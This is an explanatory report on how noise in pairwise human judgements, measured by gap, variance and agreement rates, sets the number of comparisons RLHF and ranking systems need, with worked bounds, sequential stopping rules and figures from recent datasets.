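# How noise in pairwise human comparisons changes the number of judgements a preference-learning system needs

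## Noisy comparisons and the quantities that describe them

In preference learning, a machine-learning system infers what people want from the choices they make. Usually a person sees two options, such as two video clips or two chatbot answers, and picks the better one. AI companies use these comparisons to train language models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and to rank finished models. The judgements are noisy, meaning that the same person may choose differently on another day and two people may disagree about the same pair. This noise largely determines how many judgements a system needs, and each judgement takes someone's time.

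Suppose 100 people each read a question and two chatbot answers, A and B, and say which answer is better. Seventy choose A. The website Arena collects votes of roughly this kind. Its visitors choose between answers from two anonymous chatbots, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, the site turns the votes into a ranking with a statistical model called Bradley–Terry. The example is simpler than Arena's usual data, because visitors supply their own prompts and 100 of them would not normally judge the same pair of answers.

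Each of the 100 answers is a judgement, meaning one person's answer about which of two options is better. The preference probability, p, is the chance that a randomly drawn judgement on a given pair favours the first option. The 70 votes give only an estimate of p, 0.7, and another hundred people might have produced 66 votes or 73. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys a field built on this quantity. In a dueling bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks two options to compare and sees only which one wins. The standard version assumes that p stays fixed and that judgements are independent of each other. A hundred judgements from one bored person would not be independent.

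### Gap and variance

The gap is the distance of p from one half, |p − 1/2|. It measures how strongly the judgements lean one way.

The variance of a judgement measures how far its score tends to fall from the average. If a judgement scores 1 when it favours A and 0 when it favours B, the average score is p. A vote for A has probability p and lies 1 − p from the average, while a vote for B has probability 1 − p and lies p from it. The variance is the average squared distance, p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p).

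| Preference probability p | Gap | Variance | Variance ÷ gap² | Standard deviation of the vote count, 100 judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | infinite | 5.0 votes |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 24 | 4.9 votes |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 5.25 | 4.6 votes |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 3.0 votes |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.0099 | 0.04 | 1.0 vote |

A pair near the top of the table, with p close to one half, is a near tie. A pair near the bottom, or one with p close to 0, gives a near-deterministic comparison, in which almost all judgements agree.

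It is natural to think of variance as the thing that makes a comparison hard. Di, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, offer this as the intuition behind their work: variance peaks at 1/4 when two options are much alike and drops towards zero when one is plainly better. Both ends of that description are right. Around the middle, though, variance hardly moves, and a line of algebra shows why. Of the two numbers p and 1 − p, one equals 1/2 plus the gap and the other equals 1/2 minus the gap, so

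variance = (1/2 + gap)(1/2 − gap) = 1/4 − gap².

The variance depends on the gap only through its square, so a small gap changes it little. Going from an even split to a 70–30 split lowers the variance from 0.25 to 0.21, a fall of 16%.

The last column of the table gives this in votes. The count for A typically differs from its expected value by about 4.9 votes at p = 0.6 and about 4.6 at p = 0.7, while the expected lead over an even split doubles from 10 votes to 20. The noise is almost the same for both pairs, so the 60–40 pair is harder mainly because its signal is smaller.

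What a learner has to care about is therefore noise relative to signal. The average of n judgements has a standard error (its typical distance from p) of √(variance/n). To be confident about which side of one half p lies on, the learner needs the gap to be some multiple k of that error, where k depends on how rarely the learner may be wrong. Setting gap = k√(variance/n) and solving for n gives

n = k² × variance ÷ gap².

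Between p = 0.6 and p = 0.7, this ratio falls from 24 to 5.25, a factor of about 4.6. The squared gap accounts for a factor of 4 and the lower variance for only 1.14. Further down the table, variance has the larger effect. Between p = 0.9 and p = 0.99, the ratio falls almost 14-fold, and the lower variance accounts for a factor of 9. Low variance therefore reduces the number of comparisons needed mostly for pairs on which people already agree.

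Lu, Tao and Zhang (2021), in *Variance-Dependent Best Arm Identification*, found the same ratio in a related problem, where a learner samples options with rewards between 0 and 1 to find the one with the highest average. The gap there is an option's shortfall from the best, and it can vary separately from the variance, whereas in a binary comparison each determines the other. The number of samples for each option grows with variance/gap² + 1/gap, and they proved a lower bound that matches this up to a very slowly growing factor. The second term matters at p = 0.99, where the ratio in the table is 0.04 but settling a pair takes at least one judgement. The ratio alone is too low there, and the small fixed number of judgements from the second term dominates.

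At the other extreme, where p is exactly 1/2, the ratio is infinite. Busa-Fekete and colleagues point out that since neither option is better in this case, no finite number of judgements can establish which one is.

### Two sources of randomness

The 30 votes for B can come about in two ways. People may be inconsistent with themselves, or they may disagree with each other.

In his 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed that a person "is not consistent in his comparative judgments from one occasion to the next", even about the same two objects. He used this inconsistency to build a scale of perceived quality. In his basic case, one observer judges each pair many times. He then cautiously extended the law to a group in which each member judges each pair once. He thought this was safe as long as the group was not split by prejudices for or against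 particular features of the objects.

Inconsistency is common in modern data too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) counts an annotator as inconsistent whenever their scores for two very similar items differ by 15 points or more, and finds that this happens routinely with typical annotators, not just a few careless ones.

Thurstone's worry about split groups is easy to make exact. Imagine two populations. In one, every person is undecided in the same way and picks A with probability 0.7 each time. In the other, 70% of people always pick A and 30% always pick B. Draw 100 people at random from either population, ask each of them once, and the chance of any given result is identical. Formally, if each person has a private probability of choosing A, the variance of a judgement splits into two parts:

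p(1 − p) = average variance within a person + variance of the private probabilities between people.

The sum is 0.21 + 0 for the undecided population and 0 + 0.21 for the divided one. A single binary label from each person depends only on the total.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved the general result that anonymous binary labels identify the overall preference but not its make-up. Any test for telling two such populations apart will therefore be wrong at least half the time in at least one of them. Collecting more labels of the same kind does not help, but the populations can be told apart by asking the same people again. In the undecided population, a person contradicts their own earlier answer 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), as often as two strangers disagree. In the divided population, strangers still disagree 42% of the time, but nobody contradicts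 themselves. Subtracting the rate of self-contradiction from the rate of disagreement between strangers gives the stable part of the disagreement. Saravanan and his co-authors also allow for people who have no preference and pick at random because the question offers only two answers. Binary labels cannot identify these people either.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses the word "noise" only for slips of attention, unclear instructions and similar errors, and treats disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experiences as signal worth keeping. Whether this distinction matters depends on what the labels are for. It makes no difference to someone who wants to know only which answer the population prefers, because p is the same either way, and so are the gap, the variance and the number of judgements needed. Someone deciding whether to give different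 users different answers mainly needs to know which kind of disagreement is present, and one label per person is not enough to tell.

### The Bradley–Terry model

So far p has described one pair at a time. A system that has to compare thousands of answers needs some way to carry what it learns from one pair to another, and the predominant choice is the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, according to a survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. The model gives every option a number, here called its reward, and assumes that

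p = 1/(1 + exp(−reward difference)).

The predictions depend only on differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes none of them. Equal rewards give p = 1/2, and as the difference grows, p rises towards 1 without reaching it.

The formula is easiest to handle as odds, since p/(1 − p) equals the exponential of the reward difference. A pair that splits 90–10 has odds of 9 to 1 and a reward difference of about 2.2. Halving every reward difference takes the square root of the odds, so this pair's odds fall to 3 to 1 and its split becomes 75–25. Its ratio of variance to squared gap rises from 0.56 to 3. A 60–40 pair becomes roughly 55–45, and its ratio rises from 24 to about 97.

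Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the model by adding a random disturbance to each option's true score and letting the higher total win. Doubling the size of the disturbances has exactly the same effect on p as halving all the score differences. A reward difference in this model is a difference in quality measured in units of noise, so we cannot tell from comparison data whether the judges are twice as erratic or the options are half as far apart. The formula is the same whether the disturbance comes from the act of comparing or from which annotator happens to answer, even if each annotator is perfectly consistent.

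The model can greatly reduce the number of judgements needed. With 100 options there are 4,950 pairs, each with its own p, but the model describes them all with 99 free numbers. This is one reason it underlies the standard way of training a reward model, the component of RLHF that scores a language model's answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the formula a useful approximation of human preferences that often works well.

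The model is an approximation. It requires preferences to fit a single order, so it cannot represent a population that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, as can happen when different people care about different things. It also predicts that the error rate approaches zero as the reward difference grows. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) instead assumes that a human rater answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. With this correction, p never exceeds 0.95 and the variance never falls below about 0.048, so no comparison can be nearly deterministic.

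Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that comparison data encode the preference probabilities p, whether or not any rewards lie behind them. If the Bradley–Terry assumption fails, fitting the model yields the closest set of probabilities it can express, with more weight on the pairs that people compared more often. The gap and the variance, unlike reward differences, don't require a model.

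### What a system wants from the judgements

Sample complexity is the number of judgements needed to reach a stated goal with a stated chance of error, such as finding whether the population prefers A or B with at most a 5% chance of error. It counts every judgement equally. Contractors in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds on average to compare two short clips, so a hundred judgements required between five and eight minutes of work, whichever clips they saw.

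The choice of which options to show people matters when the learner is serving real users while it collects their answers. Regret is the total quality lost during learning by choosing options other than the best. Because each comparison involves two options, regret can be defined in more than one way. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) gives the two usual definitions under the Bradley–Terry model. Average regret is the best option's reward minus the mean reward of the two options shown, and weak regret is the best option's reward minus that of the better of the two. Busa-Fekete and colleagues also average over the two options shown, but they measure the loss from each one by how far p for the best option against it exceeds one half. This avoids assuming that rewards exist.

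Suppose three answers have rewards 2, 1.8 and 0. The top two are nearly tied, with p about 0.55, and comparing them has an average regret of 0.1. Comparing the best with the worst gives p about 0.88 and an average regret of 1. Each comparison uses one judgement, and each has zero weak regret because it includes the best answer. Comparing the best answer with itself has no regret of either kind, but it gives the learner no information.

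Work on preference learning pursues four main goals, and noise does not affect them all in the same way.

- Settling a pair means finding out whether p is above or below one half. The size of p is of no interest beyond that.
- Ranking means putting many options in order, or just finding the best. Arena is the familiar case. Sun and colleagues cite a count of 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons there, an average of over 26,000 per model.
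- Fitting a reward function means learning a rule that scores options nobody has compared. Data are much thinner here: in typical RLHF data each answer appears in a single comparison, so N answers bring only N/2 judgements. The rule also has to capture how much better one option is, and the relevant measure is Fisher information, the amount a judgement reveals about the reward difference.
- Acting while learning means keeping regret low. An uninformative judgement may be cheap if both options are good, and an informative one may be expensive if one of them is bad.

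## How many judgements it takes to settle one pair

The simplest way to settle a pair is to choose a number of judgements, n, in advance, collect them all and go with the majority. If most people prefer A, the majority is wrong only if B gets at least half of the n votes. B gets (1 − p)n votes on average, which is n × gap below n/2, so a mistake requires B to exceed that average by at least n × gap.

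Hoeffding's inequality limits how often this can happen. For n independent quantities that each lie between 0 and 1, the chance that their sum exceeds its average by t or more is at most exp(−2t²/n). (MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the general form, for quantities with any bounds.) Putting t = n × gap gives

chance of error ≤ exp(−2n × gap²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to the acceptable error and solving for n gives

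n = log(1/error) ÷ (2 × gap²),

where log is the natural logarithm. For a 5% error this is about 1.5 ÷ gap². A 60–40 pair needs 150 judgements, a 55–45 pair 600 and a 51–49 pair about 15,000. Halving the gap quadruples the count. This is the inverse-square law, and near one half no method escapes it.

The formula gives counts that are sufficient but a little over twice what a majority vote needs. Adding up the exact probabilities shows that 67 judgements are enough for the 60–40 pair and about 6,760 for the 51–49 pair. The excess shrinks as the error target gets stricter, falling to about 20% at one error in a million.

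### Where variance enters

Hoeffding's formula contains no variance, because it covers the worst case, in which the variance is 1/4. Bernstein's inequality uses the actual variance, and the count becomes

n = log(1/error) × (2 × variance ÷ gap² + 2 ÷ (3 × gap)).

Replacing the variance with 1/4 makes the first term exactly Hoeffding's count. The second term adds the judgements needed to allow for rare large deviations. The sum has the same form as Lu and colleagues' result.

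For the 60–40 pair, Bernstein's count is 164, slightly worse than Hoeffding's 150. At p = 0.9, Bernstein's count is 9 and Hoeffding's is 10, and at p = 0.99 they are 5 and 7. Substituting 1/4 − gap² for the variance shows that Bernstein's formula gives a lower count only when the gap exceeds one third, which means p above 5/6 or below 1/6. Hoeffding's count is already down to 14 by that point, so knowing the variance saves only a few judgements.

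Variance also determines how quickly a majority vote improves as judgements are added. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (Wang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2022) uses a lower bound on the vote's error, which is (4 × variance)^(n/2) ÷ √(2n) for an even number n of judgements, with ties counted as errors. A standard upper bound is the same expression without the division by √(2n). Each further judgement therefore multiplies the error by roughly √(4 × variance). This factor is 0.98 at p = 0.6, 0.6 at p = 0.9 and 0.2 at p = 0.99. At p = 0.5 it is 1, so more judgements don't help.

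### Stopping at a fixed lead

Fixing the number of judgements in advance wastes some of them whenever the early ones are lopsided. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald set out in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In its basic version, the experimenter specifies the size of the gap but not which option is ahead. For a 60–40 pair, the test decides whether 60% of people prefer A or 60% prefer B.

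Gu and Xu (2023) give the procedure for a single pair in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*. It is restated below in this report's notation, where p is the share of judgements that favour the better option.

1. Start with even odds that A is the better option.
2. After a judgement for A, multiply the odds by p/(1 − p). After a judgement for B, divide them by the same number.
3. Stop when the odds reach (1 − error)/error in either direction. For a 5% error that is 19 to 1.

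A vote for A and a vote for B cancel, so the odds depend only on the lead. If A is k votes ahead, they are p/(1 − p) to the power k. The whole procedure reduces to keeping a running lead and stopping when it reaches

log((1 − error)/error) ÷ log(p/(1 − p)),

rounded up to a whole vote. For the 60–40 pair this is 7.3, so the test stops at a lead of 8. A score of 8–0 and a score of 108–100 count as equally strong evidence. This seems odd, but it follows from taking the gap as known.

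The average length comes from dividing the distance by the speed. Each judgement adds 2p − 1 to the better option's lead on average. When the test stops, that option is ahead by the threshold with probability 1 − error and behind by the same amount with probability error, so its average final lead is (1 − 2 × error) times the threshold. Hence

expected length ≈ (1 − 2 × error) × log((1 − error)/error) ÷ ((2p − 1) × log(p/(1 − p))).

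The table compares the two procedures at a 5% error.

| p | Fixed count, Hoeffding | Fixed count, exact | Lead at which the test stops | Average length, formula | Average length, whole votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 14,979 | about 6,760 | 74 | 3,312 | 3,336 |
| 0.55 | 600 | about 270 | 15 | 132 | 136 |
| 0.6 | 150 | 67 | 8 | 33 | 37 |
| 0.7 | 38 | 15 | 4 | 7.8 | 9.3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
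| 0.99 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |

(Fifteen votes at p = 0.7 leave an error of 5.001%, which the table lets pass.)

The last two columns differ more towards the bottom because the formula allows fractions of a vote. At p = 0.99 it gives 0.6 of a judgement, but the minimum is one. At p = 0.9, a lead of one vote leaves a 10% error, which is too high, while a lead of two leaves 1.2%, far lower than necessary.

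For close pairs, the sequential test needs on average about half as many judgements as the exact fixed count. The saving looks larger against Hoeffding's column, but much of that difference arises because Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the number needed. At p = 0.6, the test can finish after 8 judgements, but about one run in nine needs more than the 67 in the fixed count.

*Risk-Limiting Bayesian Polling Audits for Two Candidate Elections* (2019) applies Wald's test to samples of ballots and describes it as needing the smallest sample of any test with the same error rates, provided that the true vote share is one of the two values the test assumes.

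The test makes more errors than planned if the pair is closer than assumed. If someone sets the lead at 8, expecting a 60–40 pair, and the pair is really 55–45, the test picks the wrong option 17% of the time. If the pair is 51–49, the error is 42%, and the test still stops after about 63 judgements on average, with no sign that anything is wrong. Jain, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Mode Estimation using PPR Martingale Confidence Sequences*, found the same problem in a different setting, where a client asks many computers for the result of a calculation and some of them may lie. They set up Wald's test for at most 10% liars and a target error of 0.5%. Over 50,000 runs, the error rose above that target once the true share of liars passed 10%.

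### The information in one judgement

Information theory gives a limit that applies to every procedure. If both options are equally likely to be the better one, the correct answer to "which is better?" is worth one bit. Wang and colleagues treat a noisy judgement as that bit sent through an unreliable channel, which flips it with a fixed probability. At most 1 − H(p) bits get through, where H is the binary entropy,

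H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy is 1 at an even split, where a judgement carries nothing, and 0 when everyone agrees.

| p | Bits per judgement, 1 − H(p) | Approximation, 2.9 × gap² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.00029 | 0.00029 |
| 0.55 | 0.0072 | 0.0072 |
| 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 0.7 | 0.119 | 0.115 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.69 |

The last column shows where the inverse-square law comes from. When p is near 1/2, entropy, like variance, falls below its maximum roughly in proportion to the square of the gap between p and 1/2, and 1 − H(p) is close to 2 × gap² ÷ ln 2. A judgement on a 51–49 pair therefore carries about a hundredth of the information in a judgement on a 60–40 pair, so settling the 51–49 pair takes about a hundred times as many judgements.

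Naming the better option with a 5% chance of error, starting from even odds, takes 1 − H(0.05), or 0.71 bits of information. Each judgement of a 60–40 pair provides at most 0.029 bits, so no procedure can settle the pair with fewer than about 25 judgements on average. Wald's test takes 37. Part of the difference is due to rounding. The rest arises because only the first judgement provides the full 0.029 bits. Once A is ahead, another vote for A is partly expected and so adds less information. Wang and colleagues use the same limit to bound the number of judgements needed to sort a whole list.

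### When nobody knows p

People building a real system rarely know the gap in advance, so they have to guess it if they fix the number of judgements beforehand. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, describe this problem in website experiments, where the user has to name the smallest effect worth detecting. Guessing too low commits the user to a long experiment, and guessing too high makes them likely to miss a real effect.

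Ignorance of p has a minimum price. Jain and colleagues cite a lower bound that depends on how hard it is to tell the true split from the nearest split with a different winner. If the gap is known, the rival to 60–40 is 40–60. If it is unknown, the nearest rival is a split a hair below 50–50, which is only half as far away, so the inverse-square law suggests roughly four times as many judgements. For one pair the bound works out as

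expected length ≥ log₂(1 ÷ (2.4 × error)) ÷ (1 − H(p)),

with the information in one judgement as the divisor. At a 5% error it gives about 105 judgements for a 60–40 pair and 10,600 for a 51–49 pair.

Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019), in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking*, add a refinement for very small gaps. A method that must work for every gap without knowing it needs, up to a constant factor, at least

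(log log(1/gap²) + log(1/error)) ÷ gap²

judgements. Strictly, this holds for almost all small gaps, because a method can be tuned to do better at a few particular sizes. The double logarithm is the cost of being ready to stop at many different times, since the total chance of error has to cover all of them. It grows extremely slowly, from 2.2 at a gap of 0.01 to 2.9 at a gap of 0.0001, so the squared gap remains the term to worry about.

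#### Stopping when the majority looks convincing

An ordinary significance test with a 5% threshold keeps the risk of finding a preference that doesn't exist to 5% only if the votes are tested once, at a sample size chosen in advance. Checking the votes as they come in and stopping once the p-value falls below 5% raises that risk, because each extra check is another chance to mistake a random lead for a real one. (The p-value is the chance of a result at least this lopsided if there were no real preference, and is unrelated to the preference probability p.)

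Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, measured how often repeated testing finds an effect that doesn't exist. They simulated surveys in which respondents choose between two political candidates with randomly assigned attributes, and made every choice a coin toss, so that no attribute had any effect. They then ran a standard test on one attribute after every 10 respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. The test found an effect at least once in about 35% of 1,000 simulations. A test designed for continuous monitoring did so in fewer than 5% of the same simulations.

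Johari and colleagues found that the false-positive rate had more than doubled by 10,000 observations, and they note that it reaches 100% with unlimited data. When two options are exactly tied, the lead measured in standard errors keeps fluctuating and eventually crosses any fixed threshold. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) adds that stopping at such a crossing may be hard to detect from the data alone, because a reader would have to know how the experimenter decided to stop.

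Noise causes the most trouble when two options are nearly tied. If judges prefer the better option only 51% of the time, and one option leads 60–40 after 100 judgements, the odds that the leader is the better option are only (51/49)²⁰, or about 2.2 to 1. The leader is the wrong option 31% of the time, even though a 60–40 lead looks decisive.

#### A rule that allows constant watching

Jain and colleagues recommend a stopping rule that needs no guess about p and remains valid however often anyone checks it. After n judgements, the system calculates the probability that n tosses of a fair coin would give exactly the observed split, then multiplies it by n + 1. Judging stops when the result is no greater than the acceptable error.

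At a 5% error rate, the rule stops at 8–0, at 66–34 after 100 judgements, or at 556–444 after 1,000. The share of judgements the leading item needs falls as evidence accumulates, while the lead it needs grows from 8 to 32 to 112. Wald's test keeps the required lead fixed because it takes the gap as given. A conventional test run once, after 100 judgements, would accept 61–39. The rule requires 66–34 because it allows the results to be checked at any time.

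With p = 0.66 and a permitted error of 1%, the rule took about 124 judgements on average. Two versions of a competing method took about 469 and 871, even though the first was given the size of the gap. Jain and colleagues also proved that the rule's average number of judgements approaches the lower bound as the permitted error goes to zero.

Their comparison included a method that estimates the variance as it goes. It came last for single pairs, which they attribute to loose constants. The method's margin of error is the sum of two terms, one that shrinks with the variance and one that doesn't depend on it. For a 60–40 split after 100 judgements, with a 5% error, I calculate these terms as about 0.26 and 0.32. Together they exceed one half, so the method can't yet rule out anything. Even when all the judgements agree, it needs 60 of them before it stops. Low variance should in principle make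 such pairs quick to settle, but the second term cancels the gain.

### Ties and tolerances

A rule that keeps its error below 5% for every p, however close to one half, cannot distinguish an exact tie (p = 1/2) from values just above and just below it. When two items are tied, the rule of Jain and colleagues therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever stopping. Wald's test does stop on a tie, because it is built on the assumption that a gap exists. If the required lead is 8, it stops after 64 judgements on average and picks the winner at random.

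Practical systems avoid the endless run by setting a tolerance, a gap too small to be worth resolving. Ren and colleagues give a simple version. It compares two options until one has a clear lead or until the number of judgements reaches

log(2/error) ÷ (2 × tolerance²),

and then returns whichever is ahead. With a tolerance of 0.05 and a 5% error the cap is 738 judgements. If the true gap is at least 0.05, the answer is right at least 95% of the time. If the gap is smaller, the answer is right at least half the time, and the cost is still at most 738, where a 51–49 pair would otherwise need more than 10,000.

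Some systems need to know that a pair is a near tie, not just to get an answer for it. This costs more. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed share of votes lies within w = √(log(2/error) ÷ (2n)) of p with 95% probability. If one half also lies within w of the observed share, then p is at most 2w from one half. Choosing n so that 2w equals the tolerance gives

n = 2 × log(2/error) ÷ tolerance²,

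or 2,952 judgements for a tolerance of 0.05. With that many, every pair ends either with a winner or with a gap that is surely below the tolerance. The count is four times the cap of 738, because the margin of error has to be half as wide.

Molitor and colleagues describe a version for data that arrive continuously, in which collection stops once the interval around the estimate is narrow enough, whether or not it includes zero effect. The interval must stay valid under repeated checking, which makes it somewhat wider than w.

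The acceptable tolerance depends on whether people are undecided or divided. Picking the wrong option does little harm if everyone is undecided, but in a divided population nearly half the people get the option they like less, whichever one is picked.

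## Measuring the noise in real human judgements

A small pilot study can estimate how large the gaps are before anyone pays for a large dataset.

The pilot should use a random sample of the pairs that the full dataset will contain, since hand-picked pairs may be clearer or harder than the rest. Several people should judge each pair independently, and some of them should judge a few pairs twice. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which had people rate how similar two chatbot answers were, repeated pairs after a long delay and with the two answers swapped. In the pilot, the delay gives people time to forget their first judgement, and the swap shows whether they favour whichever answer comes first.

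The agreement rate is the chance that two people give the same answer on the same pair, and self-consistency is the chance that one person gives the same answer on a pair twice. The two are easy to confuse. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested people on both orders of each pair but gave the two orders to different annotators, so that memory of one judgement could not affect the other. A mismatch may therefore come from the order or from a difference between the two people.

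### From an agreement rate to p

Two people agree on a pair if both choose A, which has probability p², or if both choose B, which has probability (1 − p)². So

agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

This equals 1 − 2 × variance, or 1/2 + 2 × gap². An agreement rate of 73% therefore means a gap of 0.34 and a preference probability of about 0.84 (or 0.16, since agreement doesn't depend on which option is preferred).

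That conversion holds for a single pair. A dataset's agreement rate is an average over many pairs, and it determines only the average squared gap. A rate of 73% could come from a dataset in which every pair has p of about 0.84, or from one in which 46% of pairs are unanimous and 54% are coin flips (0.46 × 1 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73).

The two datasets need very different numbers of judgements. The table is for a hypothetical 1,000 pairs, judged under the stopping rule of Jain and colleagues at a 5% error, with at most 738 judgements per pair (the limit for a tolerance of 0.05).

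| | Uniform: every pair at p ≈ 0.84 | Mixed: 46% unanimous, 54% coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Two judgements agree | 73% | 73% |
| Three judgements all agree | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| Four judgements split 2–2 | 11% | 20% |
| Judgements needed for 1,000 pairs | about 18,000 | nearly 400,000 |

In the mixed dataset, the unanimous pairs each stop at 8–0 and use fewer than 4,000 judgements in total. Almost all the remaining judgements go to pairs where either answer is equally likely to be chosen, and which reach the cap without a real winner. A buyer who avoids this by taking five judgements for every pair pays for 5,000 judgements with either dataset. In the uniform dataset, the majority is then wrong on about 3% of pairs. In the mixed dataset, the 460 unanimous pairs needed only one judgement each, and the labels on the other 540 are random.

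Telling the datasets apart takes four judgements per pair. Three are not enough, because the chance that three people all agree is 1 − 3 × variance, so the average agreement rate already determines how often this happens across a dataset. With four judgements, the chance of an even split is 6 × variance², so the expected number of even splits also depends on how the variance is spread over the pairs. With 200 pairs and four judgements each, the uniform dataset should produce about 22 even splits and the mixed one about 40.

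Those 800 judgements cost little when each takes a few seconds, as with the video clips that Christiano and colleagues used. They would cost much more in *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work, where experts took 109 minutes on average the first time they graded a task. *GDPval* estimates the cost of that time at $86, so 800 gradings would cost about $69,000.

Some datasets have enough judgements to estimate p for each prompt. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, released 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in five countries. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people chose among four answers. The paper lists two older datasets, HH-RLHF and PRISM, as having one annotator per prompt, so neither can be used to calculate an agreement rate.

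*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) measures disagreement on each pair as the share of votes outside the majority, with ties split evenly. This measure is easy to read but, unlike the agreement rate, it underestimates disagreement when there are few votes. If four people voted by tossing coins, the average minority share would be 31%, against a true 50%.

### Agreement in recent datasets

Recent figures for human agreement cluster between about 70% and 80%, though they come from very different tasks. In *GDPval*, experts compared an AI model's work with a human professional's. *TripScore* (2025) had people assess travel plans, and *TaP* (2025) had them compare answers from two chatbots. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) used answers from models that handle images, and *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) used research ideas.

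| Source | Raters | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *GDPval* | Experts in the occupation, at least two per item | 70.8%, with half credit when only one rater calls a tie |
| *TripScore* | Three annotators | 71.7%, with three possible answers |
| *TaP* | Annotators judging 300 pairs | Nearly 80%, with ties allowed |
| *Multimodal RewardBench* | Three expert annotators per example | 75% without disagreement |
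| *Distill, Debate, Discover* | Human annotators | 44% exact, 90% without contradiction |

The last row shows how much depends on ties. Two annotators gave exactly the same answer 44% of the time and named opposite winners only 10% of the time. In the remaining 46%, one called a tie and the other picked a winner. *GDPval* would count each of those as half an agreement, which makes the rate 67%. So the same judgements support 44%, 67% or 90%. (The sample was also small, and the interval around the 44% runs from 30% to 58%.)

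*TripScore* itself converts its agreement rate into the accuracy of a single rater, and calculates that a typical annotator matches the underlying truth 83.9% of the time. The calculation allows for more than two answers, where two people who are both wrong agree only if they choose the same wrong answer. With two possible answers, the same agreement rate would give 83%. Both figures assume that annotators are equally reliable on every item, which is not true of the mixed dataset above.

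An agreement rate also depends on which pairs are compared and what instructions the annotators receive. In *GDPval*, experts agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. A pilot with weak models will therefore overestimate agreement on later comparisons between strong ones. *Multimodal RewardBench* raised its rate from 63% to 75% by improving the instructions, so part of the original noise came from the instructions rather than the annotators.

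Filtering can completely hide noise from agreement figures. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe 40,476 pairs, each judged by three to five people from a pool of more than 6,400, and report a weighted kappa of 0.89. Kappa is agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the weighted form penalises large disagreements more than small ones. They calculated it after keeping only the three most similar judgements on each pair and dropping pairs where even those three were far apart. If five people choose between A and B, at least three of them always agree, so keeping the three most similar judgements would give perfect agreement even if everyone tossed a coin. The effect is milder on the six-step scale used here, but the figure still describes the cleaned labels, and someone planning a new dataset needs the agreement rate before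 cleaning.

Older estimates describe noise as a flip rate, the share of labels that contradict the answer taken as correct. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) puts published rates at roughly 20–40%. Most of the rates in its table are for labels from AI systems. The one entry for human labels, on a set of chatbot questions called MT-Bench, is 19–37%. If every pair had the same flip rate, that range would correspond to agreement of 69% to 53%.

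Measuring a flip rate requires a correct label to compare with, usually an expert's, but experts are noisy too. If crowd workers and experts each independently choose the better answer 84% of the time, a crowd worker's label will contradict a single expert's label 27% of the time, even though the worker is as reliable as the expert.

### Disagreement and carelessness

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the individual labels in two datasets to find out why people disagreed. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. They called a pair contested if annotators preferred different answers, excluding pairs where no one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were contested. Weighted kappa on these unfiltered labels was 0.268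 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, both far below 0.89.

Three of the researchers then read contested examples and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories in four classes. One pair can have several causes, so the shares overlap.

| Class | Main causes | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | The prompt allows more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
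| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

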